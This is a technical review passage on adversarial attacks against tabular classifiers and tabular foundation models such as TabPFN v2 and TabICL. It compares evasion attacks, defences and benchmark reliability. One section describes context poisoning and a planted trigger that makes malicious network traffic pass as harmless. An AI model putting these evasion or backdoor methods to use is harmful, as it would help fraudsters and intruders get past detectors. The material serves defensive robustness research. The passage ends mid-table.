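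## Pretraining and tabular foundation models

TabPFN v2 is a tabular foundation model, a transformer that learns from millions of synthetic tables and then classifies rows of a new table without further training. It and a similar model, TabICL, classify clean rows about as well as the best conventional models. But the CAA attack overturns far more of their correct detections than of STG's. No study has shown that pretraining makes a tabular classifier more robust to attacks.

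Pretraining takes two forms. Self-supervised pretraining uses the table the model will later classify, without the labels. A foundation model learns from many other tables, which don't have to include data on loans or phishing addresses.

### Pretraining on the same table

In self-supervised pretraining, VIME learns to find and restore altered entries before it learns to distinguish good loans from bad. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Learning for Non-Sequential Tabular Data* (2024) explains that a value far from what would be expected from related features has probably been altered. An instalment of $332.14 on a $20,000 loan would be an example. TabTransformer has a similar optional stage that hides entries or replaces them with random values. TabNet and SAINT also have optional pretraining stages.

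VIME is probably the only pretrained network in TabularBench. Simonetto and colleagues tuned the share of entries that VIME alters during pretraining, but they list no pretraining settings for TabTransformer or TabNet.

After ordinary training, VIME has the second-highest robust accuracy of the five networks on URL (49.5%) but only 2.4% on LCLD, so pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness. Whether it helps or hurts is unclear, because the benchmark doesn't include a version of VIME without pretraining, and VIME also differs from the other networks in its encoder and its penalty for inconsistent predictions.

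One could test whether pretraining affects robustness by training VIME's network once from random weights and once from pretrained weights, then attacking both versions with CAA. No published study appears to have done this for any tabular architecture.

Mazrouei (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?*, came closest to testing whether pretraining improves robustness to attacks, but tested missing values instead. He trained the same encoder with and without pretraining on 14 classification tasks, using 10% of the labels. The pretrained version's AUC was higher by an average of 0.025 when he deleted 30% of the test values at random, and by 0.042 when he deleted the highest values in each numerical column. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even a clear gain would be weak evidence of robustness to CAA, because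 the deletions did not depend on the model.

In image experiments reported in *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), self-supervised pretraining before adversarial training improved robustness to attacks by around 3% and nearly halved the number of training epochs. Adversarial training made a larger difference than pretraining. Whether these results hold for tabular data is unknown.

### How a foundation model classifies a row

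*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFN v2, a transformer pretrained on about 100 million synthetic tables. To make each table, a generator draws a random causal graph, feeds noise into its root nodes and passes the values along the edges through small neural networks, decision trees and other functions. It then picks some nodes as features and one as the label. The transformer receives each table with some labels hidden and learns to predict them.

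This happens once, and took two weeks on eight graphics processors. A lender could then classify an application as follows:

1. Assemble a context of past loans, each with its features and its outcome.
2. Add the new application, without a label.
3. Pass everything through the transformer, which represents the cells of the table as vectors. Each layer first mixes information across the features of a row and then across the rows of a column.
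4. Read off the probability of a charge-off for the new application.

The weights stay fixed, so the context serves the purpose that training serves for other models. New rows can draw on the context but not on one another, so an attack can submit 100 candidate rows together without the interference that SAINT's attention between rows could cause.

*TabICL* (2025) describes a model made of three transformers. The first processes the table column by column, the second condenses each row into a single vector, and the third compares the new row's vector with those of the labelled rows.

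Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, looked for simple rules that reproduce what these models predict. For TabPFN v2, the rule is a weighted vote:

P(charged off) ≈ Σ aⱼ, summed over the context loans j that were charged off

Here aⱼ is the attention weight from the new row to context loan j in one late layer, and the weights add up to 1. Across 49 datasets, the vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's. TabICL behaves more like a classifier that averages the vectors of the context rows in each class and picks the class whose average is nearest to the new row.

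Suppose that, for one application, a model puts all its attention on three loans in its context, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 on two charged-off loans and 0.3 on a repaid one. The estimated risk is 0.7, and the lender rejects the application. If an attacker can alter the application so that the weights become 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the risk falls to 0.4 and the lender accepts it. The attacker does this without changing the context, by making the application more similar to the repaid loan. TabPFN v2 may be vulnerable to this because its attention usually concentrates on a few rows.

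### TabPFN v2 and TabICL under attack

Djilani and colleagues attacked both models on LCLD, URL and WIDS. They left out CTU and Malware because those datasets have more than 500 features, the most that the models could handle. The attacker knows the weights and the context but can change only the row that the model classifies.

The context held up to 10,000 rows, enough for the whole URL training set but only about 1% of the 915,000 training loans in LCLD. To avoid an unlucky sample, Djilani and colleagues drew ten, with and without balancing the classes, and kept the one that gave TabPFN v2 the best MCC on validation data.

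The table shows the share of the critical class that each model correctly identifies before and after CAA, averaged over five attack seeds. XGBoost's scores come from MOEVA alone.

| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabPFN v2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
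| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |

By calculation, CAA overturns 85% of TabPFN v2's correct detections on LCLD, 74% on URL and 56% on WIDS, compared with 20%, 39% and 18% of STG's.

Djilani and colleagues' conclusion that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones holds in comparison with STG but not with the five conventional networks as a group. Both foundation models score higher than four of the five on LCLD and three of the five on URL, but on WIDS they beat only TabNet. Overall, they are about as robust as XGBoost, the kind of model they are most likely to replace.

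Clean performance again predicts robustness poorly. Both foundation models have a higher clean MCC than all five conventional networks on URL and WIDS. Hollmann and colleagues found TabPFN v2 robust to outliers, which they created by multiplying randomly chosen cells by random numbers. Like Mazrouei's deletions, these changes did not target the model's weak points.

Part of STG's lead may come from its threshold. It flags more rows than the foundation models, and so makes more false alarms. These rates are calculated from each model's clean results:

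| Model | Good borrowers rejected | Legitimate addresses flagged | Survivors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 36% | 9.5% | 22% |
| TabPFN v2 | 30% | 3.9% | 13% |
| TabICL | 30% | 4.0% | 16% |

Nobody has tested the models at equal false alarm rates. On LCLD, the difference in false alarms looks too small to explain a gap of more than 40 points, because RLN rejects about as many good borrowers as STG and still scores zero.

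STG also learned from far more loans than the foundation models had in their context. But when Djilani and colleagues enlarged TabPFN v2's context from 1,000 rows to 10,000, its robust accuracy fell sharply on LCLD and rose only slightly on URL and WIDS. Training STG on the same 10,000 loans would show how much of its lead depends on its larger training set.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of pretraining. TabPFN v2 cannot classify without it, so there is no unpretrained version to attack, and its architecture differs from those of the conventional networks. A comparison between foundation models would be better controlled. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists Real-TabPFN, which keeps TabPFN v2's architecture but continues its pretraining on real tables. Attacking both models while giving them the same context would show whether the choice of pretraining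 data affects robustness.

### Hardening the weights or the context

Djilani and colleagues tried two defences that both use altered rows with their correct labels. Adversarial fine-tuning (AFT) changes the model's weights, as ordinary adversarial training does. Adversarial in-context learning (AICL) changes the context instead.

AFT and AICL both start by dividing the labelled rows into several parts. One part is treated as new rows, and the rest serve as its context. An attack with a budget of 0.3 alters the rows in that part to make the model misclassify them. AFT then adjusts the model's weights so that it classifies the altered rows correctly, while AICL puts the altered rows into the context in place of the originals. Each part is attacked in turn, and the process repeats with new divisions for up to 20 rounds. AICL always starts its attack from the original version of a row, so the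 changes don't accumulate beyond the budget.

Suppose a bad loan in the context has an amount of $10,000, and the attack lowers it to $9,000, with a matching instalment, so that the model would accept it. AICL stores the $9,000 version, still labelled "charged off". When a real applicant later tries the same change, her application resembles a loan that the context marks as bad. This fits the weighted vote that Biloš and colleagues found in TabPFN v2, though neither team has checked whether AICL works this way.

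Each cell below gives robust accuracy under CAA, first for TabPFN v2 and then for TabICL. The first column names the attack that generated the altered rows for the defence.

| Defence | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% / 10.2% | 25.2% / 20.2% | 30.8% / 30.5% |
| AFT with CAPGD | 12.8% / 4.3% | 31.8% / 16.8% | 25.7% / 14.8% |
| AFT with CAA | 12.0% / 20.4% | 31.2% / 22.6% | 31.1% / 32.2% |
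| AICL with CAPGD | 14.7% / 20.8% | 25.9% / 31.0% | 42.5% / 50.3% |
| AICL with CAA | 41.2% / 39.6% | 69.4% / 75.6% | 51.5% / 54.7% |

AICL with CAA makes both models much more robust on every dataset, and flagging more rows doesn't explain the gains. TabPFN v2's clean recall changes by about one point or less, and the calculated false alarm rates of both models rise by less than three points. On URL, for example, the share of legitimate addresses that TabPFN v2 wrongly flags rises from 3.9% to 5.6%.

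Fine-tuning helps little, and with CAPGD it makes TabICL easier to attack on all three datasets. Djilani and colleagues suggest that changing the context works better because these models rely on it more than on their weights when given a new task. Another possible explanation is that the learning rate, one millionth, was often too low to change the weights enough to matter. But fine-tuning with CAPGD changed them enough to cut TabICL's clean recall on WIDS from 75.5% to 54.6%.

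Testing a defence with CAPGD alone can make it look much more robust than it is. On URL, AICL with CAPGD raises TabPFN v2's accuracy against CAPGD from 47.6% to 94.7%, but accuracy against CAA is only 25.9%, almost the same as with no defence. Both versions of fine-tuning do better against CAA on this dataset, although Djilani and colleagues write that AICL does better in all cases.

The scores for AICL with CAA need similar caution because the defence used the same attack as the test. A different search method might find weaknesses that CAA's altered rows don't cover. Djilani and colleagues prove that, under five regularity assumptions, AICL's changes to the context eventually stabilise, but a stable context is not necessarily robust.

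### Compared with adversarially trained networks

The next table compares the best results for the foundation models with those of the conventional networks that Djilani and colleagues attacked again. It omits TabNet, which no longer classifies usefully on LCLD and WIDS after adversarial training.

| Model | Defence | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | Adversarial training | 69.9% | 52.9% | 65.2% |
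| RLN | Adversarial training | 63.0% | 52.3% | 66.6% |
| VIME | Adversarial training | 10.2% | 67.8% | 52.3% |
| STG | Adversarial training | 13.4% | 89.8% | 45.1% |
| STG | None | 52.6% | 56.9% | 63.6% |
| TabPFN v2 | AICL with CAA | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| TabICL | AICL with CAA | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |

Djilani and colleagues describe the hardened foundation models as consistently more resilient, and these models never fail as badly as STG and VIME do on LCLD. But RLN and TabTransformer are more consistent than the foundation models. Their worst scores, 52.3% and 52.9%, are more than ten percentage points above the foundation models' worst scores. An undefended STG also beats both hardened foundation models on LCLD and WIDS.

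The results on URL favor foundation models most. The hardened TabICL has higher robust accuracy there than RLN, TabTransformer and VIME, and it wrongly flags about 59 of every 1,000 legitimate addresses, compared with 79 to 86 for those three. STG has a higher robust accuracy, 89.8%, but wrongly flags 218 per 1,000. A security team that cannot tolerate many false alarms would have good reason to choose TabICL.

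The comparison favours the foundation models in that their best scores come from a defence that includes the test attack, while the conventional networks trained against PGD, a weaker attack that ignores the feature rules. AICL with CAPGD is a closer match to PGD training, since CAPGD also relies on gradients alone. With that defence, TabPFN v2 scores 14.7%, 25.9% and 42.5%, well below RLN on every dataset. Nobody has reported what the conventional networks would gain from training against CAA.

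### Making pretraining itself adversarial

AFT and AICL both start from a model pretrained without attacks. A third option is to attack the synthetic tables during pretraining, so that the model learns to classify altered rows in any table. This would take a lot of compute, but the model's developers would have to do it only once.

This has some theoretical support. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer on tasks in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. After adversarial pretraining, the model needs only ordinary labelled examples to become an optimally robust classifier for a new task, which standard pretraining does not achieve even with unlimited data. Adversarial pretraining can also lower clean accuracy, and more data does not eliminate that loss.

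Real tables do not follow Gaussian distributions, and TabPFN v2 is far more complex than a linear transformer, so the result is only a reason to run the experiment. Peroni and colleagues use the term "adversarial training" for a different method, which does not alter rows to fool the model.

### Newer versions and other foundation models

The models that Djilani and colleagues tested now have newer versions. TabPFN-2.5 came out in late 2025, followed by *TabPFN-3* (2026) in May and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) in September, and TabICL also has a second version. None of these newer versions appears to have a published CAA score.

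Newer versions of TabPFN would allow a better comparison. According to the credit risk review, TabPFN-2.5 handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 features, which is enough features for CTU. TabPFN-3 handles up to a million rows with 200 features, so its context could hold all the LCLD training loans. That would remove STG's advantage in data.

Other foundation models differ in their pretraining data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Mitra's synthetic tables come from a mixture of causal graphs and tree ensembles, and that some models use collections of real tables. These differences might affect robustness, but there seem to be no constrained attacks on Mitra or on two other recent models, LimiX and TabFM. *TabAttackBench* (2025) benchmarks attacks on logistic regression, a plain MLP, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer, but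 not on any foundation model.

The main evidence from outside Luxembourg comes from *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, in which Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network traffic datasets, with 2,000 labelled rows for each model. For each target, they trained a small neural network to imitate its probabilities, attacked the imitation with a form of PGD and submitted the altered rows to the target. They also altered rows at random within the same limits. The difference between the two success rates shows how much choosing the direction of the changes improves the attack.

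On the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, the attack flipped up to 38 percentage points more of TabPFN-2.5's predictions than random noise did, and up to 38.5 points more of XGBoost's. On the N-BaIoT dataset, the largest gaps were 54 points for TabPFN-2.5 and 52 for XGBoost.

TabICL's results were less regular. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack's advantage over random noise was 35 points at the smallest budget and less than one point at the largest. Random noise fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did at the largest budget, though the attack had not become weaker. On N-BaIoT, the advantage grew with the budget, from almost nothing to 51 points.

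As in Djilani and colleagues' results, the foundation models look no safer than XGBoost. Nassiri and colleagues did not test STG, so their results can't confirm its lead. Their attack allowed every feature to change and enforced no relations between features, so some altered rows may describe traffic that no computer could send.

### Attacks on the context

A tabular foundation model uses labelled rows, called the context, each time it makes a prediction, which gives attackers another target. An attacker can change the new row and leave the context clean (evasion), or change the context, in which case the new row can be genuine (context poisoning).

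*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested the simplest form of context poisoning on 30 datasets. The attack copies a row that the model classified correctly, gives the copy the wrong label and puts it in the context in place of another row. One copy flipped 53% of predictions by TabICLv2 and 65% by TabPFN-3.5, and three flipped almost all of them. Copies with the correct label flipped almost none, so the false label caused the errors. A random forest trained on the same poisoned rows was also easy to mislead, so the weakness is not unique to foundation models. However, a poisoned row affects a foundation model immediately, without retraining.

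Nassiri and colleagues planted a hidden trigger by setting a few features to an extreme value in 10 of the 2,000 context rows and labelling those rows harmless. On CIC-IDS2017, malicious traffic with the same trigger then passed as harmless 96% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and more than 99% with TabICL. Accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed.

Biloš and colleagues also used corrupted data to compare TabPFN with XGBoost, but their aim was to lower accuracy overall. One of their methods flips the labels of the context rows that attract the most attention, and another distorts the distances between rows. They refitted the baseline models on the corrupted data, so the comparison covers how well each method learns from it. The comparison does not show how far a fraudster would have to change one application to get it accepted, and a model that does well on one test could do badly on the other.

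A lender that uses AICL has to consider both threats, because its protection against evasion comes entirely from the altered rows in the context. Anyone who can edit the context can remove that protection without changing the model.

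## Whether the attacks were strong enough to rank the models

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of rows in the attacked class that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. An attack gives only an upper bound on that share, because it may miss changes that would cause an error. A stronger attack can only lower the bound.

The bound can be very loose. Until 2024, the best gradient attack for constrained tabular data was CPGD, the predecessor of CAPGD. When Simonetto and colleagues ran CPGD against RLN on the loan data (LCLD), the network caught 68.3% of the bad loans both before and after the attack. CAPGD cut that to 0.2%.

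High scores are therefore more provisional than low ones. A stronger attack might reduce STG's 53.6% on LCLD, but RLN's score there cannot go much lower. Proving that STG is more robust would take a lower bound on its accuracy under attack, meaning a proof that no allowed change can flip its predictions for certain rows. The benchmark papers don't provide one, so the ranking depends on how likely CAA was to find STG's weaknesses.

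### Masked gradients and their signs

Masked gradients hide a model's weak points from attacks that follow the gradient. Suppose a model gives a $10,000 loan a risk of 0.7, and the risk barely changes until the amount goes below $9,500, where it falls to 0.3. The gradient at $10,000 is close to zero, so it doesn't steer CAPGD towards a lower amount. MOEVA tries different amounts without using the gradient, so it may find the drop in risk.

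The problem was common in image research. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also list five signs of the problem:

- An attack that takes one step works better than one that takes many.
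- An attack that ignores the gradient works better than one that follows it.
- An attack with no distance limit still fails on some inputs.
- Random changes fool the model where a gradient attack does not.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The signs about distance assume that an attacker can change the whole input, which may not hold for tabular data. For example, a phishing detector that used only immutable features would resist an attack at any distance, and its high robustness score would be correct.

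CAPGD can also fail because of the constraints on the features. On the botnet data (CTU), which has 360 constraints, CAPGD flips none of the five networks' detections, although MOEVA flips all of TabNet's. When a gradient attack fails on every model, the constraints are a more likely cause than the individual networks' gradients.

A model that shows none of the signs may still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers who treat the list as conclusive, because it does not cover every case.

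### Rankings under CAPGD and under CAA

Djilani and colleagues ran CAPGD alone and the full CAA on seven models that have gradients. Each cell gives robust accuracy under CAPGD and then under CAA, for models without any defence:

| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 56.1% → 52.6% | 71.5% → 56.9% | 64.2% → 63.6% |
| TabTransformer | 36.9% → 5.6% | 9.4% → 8.3% | 47.5% → 46.0% |
| TabPFN v2 | 22.4% → 9.0% | 47.6% → 25.2% | 49.2% → 30.8% |
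| TabICL | 18.5% → 10.2% | 82.9% → 20.2% | 38.2% → 30.5% |
| TabNet | 7.3% → 0.3% | 17.9% → 9.1% | 7.9% → 5.5% |
| VIME | 3.6% → 2.8% | 54.4% → 47.1% | 50.7% → 50.3% |
| RLN | 0.2% → 0.0% | 11.5% → 10.6% | 62.1% → 60.9% |

Some of the models' rankings change with the attack. On URL, the phishing dataset, TabICL ranks first under CAPGD, more than 11 points ahead of STG, but fourth under CAA. A security team that tested only with CAPGD would therefore choose TabICL to detect phishing. On LCLD, TabTransformer drops from second under CAPGD to fourth under CAA. STG ranks first on LCLD and WIDS under both attacks.

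The foundation models tend to lose more than the others when the MOEVA search is added to the gradient attack CAPGD. On WIDS, the five conventional networks lose at most 2.4 more points, while TabICL loses 7.7 and TabPFN v2 loses 18.4. A study that used only gradient attacks would therefore make foundation models look more robust than they are.

CAPGD scores are also less repeatable than CAA scores. The same trained TabTransformer scored 27.1% on LCLD under CAPGD in the 2024 tests and 36.9% in the 2025 tests, while its CAA scores were 7.9% and 5.6%.

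The choice of attack still affects the results after adversarial training. Among the adversarially trained networks on URL, VIME ranks last under CAPGD, with 78.8%, but third under CAA, with 67.8%. On HELOC, a dataset of homeowners' credit histories, a TabPFN v2 hardened with rows generated by CAPGD keeps 67.9% under CAPGD and 7.4% under CAA.

### Rows made against other models

An attacker who knows a model's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If rows made against another model work better than a direct attack, the direct attack has failed to find some rows that fool the model. Djilani and colleagues ran transfer tests on nine models, including the random forest and XGBoost, testing each on rows made against the other eight.

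The best transferred rows beat direct CAPGD in six of the 21 combinations in the table above. The table below lists these six, followed by STG's results for comparison. The last column shows the model's lowest score on rows made against any other model.

| Model and dataset | Direct CAPGD | Direct CAA | Best transfer (source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL, URL | 82.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% (RLN) |
| TabTransformer, LCLD | 36.9% | 5.6% | 14.1% (RLN, VIME) |
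| TabPFN v2, LCLD | 22.4% | 9.0% | 9.9% (VIME) |
| TabICL, LCLD | 18.5% | 10.2% | 8.8% (VIME) |
| TabNet, LCLD | 7.3% | 0.3% | 5.5% (RLN) |
| TabPFN v2, WIDS | 49.2% | 30.8% | 46.2% (TabICL) |
| STG, LCLD | 56.1% | 52.6% | 59.8% (TabTransformer) |
| STG, URL | 71.5% | 56.9% | 81.3% (VIME) |
| STG, WIDS | 64.2% | 63.6% | 70.1% (RLN) |

TabICL's gradients on URL are almost certainly masked. Rows made against any of the other eight models lower TabICL's score more than running CAPGD on TabICL itself does, and rows made against RLN lower it more than even the full CAA does. CAPGD found nearly all of the rows that fool RLN, since adding MOEVA lowers RLN's score by less than one more point. So RLN's gradient is a better guide to TabICL's weaknesses than TabICL's own gradient. The feature rules can't explain this, because they are the same for both models.

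The cause could be numerical instability, which Athalye and colleagues list as a source of wrong gradients. Djilani and colleagues noticed that TabPFN v2 is sometimes numerically unstable, and TabICL may have a similar problem.

STG shows no such sign, since transferred rows are less effective against it than direct CAPGD on all three datasets. But transfer can only expose weaknesses that STG shares with another model. On URL, only MOEVA beats CAPGD against STG, so STG's score there depends on how good MOEVA's search is.

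STG is a poor source of transferred rows because CAA returns the original row when its attack fails. On LCLD, CAA flips STG's prediction for only about 13 of every 100 bad loans, so most of the rows passed to the other models are real, unaltered loans. RLN catches 58.0% of the transferred rows, but this does not show that RLN is robust.

The transfer results also tighten some upper bounds on robust accuracy. TabICL's is at most 17.5% on URL and 8.8% on LCLD, rather than the 20.2% and 10.2% from CAA. The bounds would be tighter still if a row counted as safe only when it survived the direct attack and all eight sets of transferred rows. Djilani and colleagues saved the rows and could replay them with almost no computation, but they report the result for each source separately.

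Another test used an attacker who has a copy of TabPFN v2 but not the labelled loans that the lender gives it as context. Rows made with a different sample of loans leave the lender's model with 32.6% on LCLD, compared with 9.2% when the attacker has the exact context. Keeping the context secret seems to help, but an attacker could use VIME instead and bring the model down to 9.9% without a copy of TabPFN v2.

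### More gradient steps and longer searches

If an attack has found nearly all the adversarial examples it can, running it for longer should make little difference. Simonetto and colleagues varied the number of CAPGD steps from 5 to 100 (default 10) and the number of MOEVA generations from 50 to 1,000 (default 100).

Increasing the number of gradient steps from 10 to 100 makes little difference, never lowering a score by more than 3.7 points. STG's score on URL stays at 58.0% throughout. MOEVA alone lowers it to 58.2%, so CAPGD adds almost nothing however long it runs, and the stable score is not evidence that STG is robust.

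Longer searches matter much more in some cases. These are robust accuracies under CAA after ordinary training:

| Model and dataset | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG, URL | 64.5% | 58.0% | 48.2% | 43.7% |
| VIME, URL | 53.8% | 49.5% | 34.7% | 28.5% |
| TabNet, URL | 14.0% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| RLN, CTU | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME, CTU | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
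| STG, CTU | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| STG, LCLD | 53.7% | 53.6% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| STG, WIDS | 63.9% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 61.6% |

On CTU, the default search was too short to rank the networks. After 100 generations, RLN looks nearly as robust as STG and TabTransformer, with a published detection rate of 94.0%. After 1,000, it detects no botnet traffic, while STG still detects 95.3% and TabTransformer 95.1%.

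STG still leads on URL, although its original score was at least 14 points too high. VIME's score drops by even more, so the gap between the two widens from 8.5 points to 15.2. STG's score was still falling between 200 and 1,000 generations, so more generations would probably push it below 43.7%. But on LCLD, running twenty times as many generations doesn't change STG's score.

STG scores 95.3% on CTU regardless of the number of steps, the number of generations or the distance. This may be one of the few results that can be proved. If STG's open gates cover only immutable features, no attack can change its predictions, so 95.3% is exact.

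Foundation models have been tested less thoroughly. Djilani and colleagues ran attacks for 50, 100 and 200 generations. On URL, the scores of both TabPFN v2 and TabICL fell by more than half from 50 to 200 generations, while STG's score fell by only about a quarter. The foundation models' scores also fell on WIDS but hardly changed on LCLD.

The published URL scores for the foundation models, 25.2% and 20.2%, are therefore probably too high, and a longer search could widen STG's lead over them. Computing time may be why nobody has run a longer search. Attacking a foundation model with CAA takes about an hour on a GPU, and MOEVA accounts for more than 90% of that time, so 1,000 generations would take roughly ten hours.

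### Larger distances

Simonetto and colleagues also repeated the attack with distance budgets of 0.25, 1 and 5. A budget of 5 lets 25 features move across their full range. STG has the highest or joint-highest score on every dataset at budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. However, its lead over VIME on URL shrinks to 0.2 points at a budget of 1, which is well within the variation between attack runs.

The models ranked below STG change order more. On WIDS, TabTransformer narrowly beats VIME at ε = 0.25 but trails it by five points at ε = 1. At ε = 5, every network on WIDS scores below 9%, so the ranking means little.

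Some models score higher at ε = 5 than at ε = 1, a sign that the search does worse in a larger space. STG's score on LCLD rises the most, but TabTransformer's score on LCLD also rises, from 2.2% to 7.1%, and TabNet's on WIDS rises from 1.9% to 5.2%. CAA could avoid this by keeping the successful attacks from smaller budgets before it starts on a larger one.

Djilani and colleagues report that the foundation models' scores on LCLD and URL level off between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. This is another warning sign, because it probably means that CAA failed to exploit the extra distance. Taken at face value, the scores would put both models above STG on URL at ε = 1, where STG keeps only 16.1%. But all five conventional networks fall to about 16% or less under the same rules, so the larger budget clearly gives an attacker useful options.

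### Is TabNet robust at a distance of 5?

In TabularBench, a TabNet trained adversarially with added rows keeps more than 40% accuracy on URL even at ε = 5, while one trained adversarially without them falls to zero. The first result could be another case of collapse, because a classifier that labels nearly everything as phishing would also resist attacks with a large budget.

The clean results make that unlikely. Simonetto and colleagues plotted the most robust model of each kind, which for TabNet with added rows should be the one trained with CTGAN. That model has an MCC of 0.709 and wrongly flags a calculated 20% or so of legitimate addresses. The TabNet without added rows, which falls to zero, is closer to a constant classifier, with an MCC of 0.495 and a false alarm rate of 59%.

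Two explanations remain. The model may recognise many phishing addresses by features that the attacker cannot change, which would also explain the similar scores of the other TabNets trained with added rows. Or the search may do badly in a larger space, as it does against STG on LCLD. One could test this by replacing a phishing row's changeable features with those of legitimate addresses and keeping the combinations that satisfy the rules. If the model still flagged every one, the unchangeable features would be the likely reason.

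### Attacks that might beat CAA

Simonetto and colleagues report that CAA outperforms all earlier attacks in 17 of 20 combinations of network and dataset. This count treats a tie with MOEVA as a win, since MOEVA is part of CAA. In two of the other three combinations, STG and TabTransformer on CTU, no attack they tried changes any prediction. CAA loses only on LCLD with STG, where the older search attack BF* lowers the score to 53.0%, compared with 53.6% for CAA, but takes more than three times as long.

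That loss is small, and across all the experiments BF* succeeded on only five original rows where both CAPGD and MOEVA failed. All three attacks could still miss the same adversarial examples, so newer methods are a more useful check.

*Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, 2025) introduced TCGE, a method that can be added to existing attacks built for unconstrained data. TCGE applies the largest change that the feature rules allow, so every altered row is valid. In tests on four constrained domains, it was faster and more effective than a specialised attack for constrained tables. Running it on TabularBench's public models would show whether it can lower the scores that CAA leaves high, especially STG's on LCLD.

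*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies *CaFA* to tabular data and describes its different approach to constraints. The attack extracts constraints from the data, alters a row with a version of PGD that treats each type of feature differently, and checks the result with a logic solver. If the row breaks a constraint, the attack lets some features vary until the solver finds a valid row. Because *CaFA* starts from the model's gradient, masked gradients could mislead it as they mislead CAPGD, so its failure against TabICL or STG would be weak evidence that those models are robust.

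An attack designed for STG would be more informative. MOEVA currently starts from copies of the original row, but it could start from the rows that came closest to fooling STG in the transfer tests, then run for 1,000 generations with several random starts. If STG still caught about half of the bad loans, its lead on LCLD would be much harder to attribute to a weak attack.

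## Which factor matters most and how stable the rankings are

Adversarial training raises robust accuracy by more than 30 points on average on the loan and phishing data, but by only 8 on the hospital data. The choice of network matters much more than the choice of added rows after ordinary training, but the two have more similar effects after adversarial training. The ranking of the networks changes with both the training method and the dataset, and nobody knows how much of that change comes from random variation between training runs.

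### Averaging over the other factors

TabularBench covers nearly every combination of network, training method and added rows, so the effect of one factor can be estimated by averaging over the others. For example, the effect of architecture is the difference between the highest and lowest network averages, where each network's robust accuracy is averaged over its seven augmentation settings (no added rows and the six methods).

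The figures below are calculated in this way from the detailed results of Simonetto and colleagues. They leave out TabNet because its collapsed models score close to 0% or 100% and would dominate the averages. The WIDS figures also leave out CTGAN because RLN and VIME collapse with it. CTU is left out because several networks collapse on it and the default attack was too short to rank the rest.

| Dataset and training | Mean robust accuracy | Range of architecture means | Range of augmentation means |
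|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, ordinary | 13% | 44 points | 9 points |
| LCLD, adversarial | 56% | 17 points | 34 points |
| URL, ordinary | about 32% | about 48 points | 19 points |
| URL, adversarial | 64% | 23 points | 17 points |
| WIDS, ordinary | 51% | 16 points | 9 points |
| WIDS, adversarial | 59% | 14 points | 17 points |

Adversarial training has the largest average effect on LCLD, at 43 points. The mean survival rate rises from 22% to 87%, so flagging more applicants doesn't explain the effect.

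However, part of adversarial training's effect depends on added rows. On LCLD, it raises the mean from 16% to 39% without added rows and from 13% to 59% with them, twice as large a gain. Added rows don't raise the mean in ordinary training, so they help on this dataset only when combined with adversarial training.

After ordinary training on LCLD, the gap between the best and worst architectures is 44 points, but only 7 without STG, because TabTransformer, VIME and RLN all do badly. On URL, STG and VIME are far ahead of TabTransformer and RLN. A company that uses ordinary training can therefore gain a lot by choosing the right architecture, but little by switching between the weak ones.

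### Why the ranges are hard to compare

On LCLD after adversarial training, the range across augmentation choices is twice the range across architectures, but this does not show that added rows matter twice as much.

If neither factor had any effect and the 28 scores were normally distributed around the same value, the gap between the highest and lowest means would still be about 1.7 times as large for augmentations as for architectures, on average. Each augmentation mean averages only four scores, while each architecture mean averages seven, so the augmentation means would vary more. There are also seven augmentation means and only four architecture means, and the gap between the highest and lowest tends to grow with the number of values.

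A range also depends heavily on which options the researchers included. On LCLD after adversarial training, the models without added rows have the lowest augmentation mean, and comparing only the six methods reduces the range from 34 points to 21. Some of the models without added rows may also have had a smaller training budget. If so, part of the 34-point range is not due to the rows.

The results also depend on the measure. CTGAN has the highest mean robust accuracy in this group, but its models also reject many more good borrowers. With survival rate instead of robust accuracy, the augmentation range falls to 27 points and the architecture range rises to 22. TVAE becomes the best method, with an average survival rate of 97%.

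The share of the total variation that each factor explains is less sensitive to the number of options. The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the overall mean. Differences among the architecture means account for one share of this sum, and differences among the augmentation means account for another. Neither factor explains the rest by itself.

| Dataset and training | Architecture | Augmentation | Remainder |
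|---|---|---|---|
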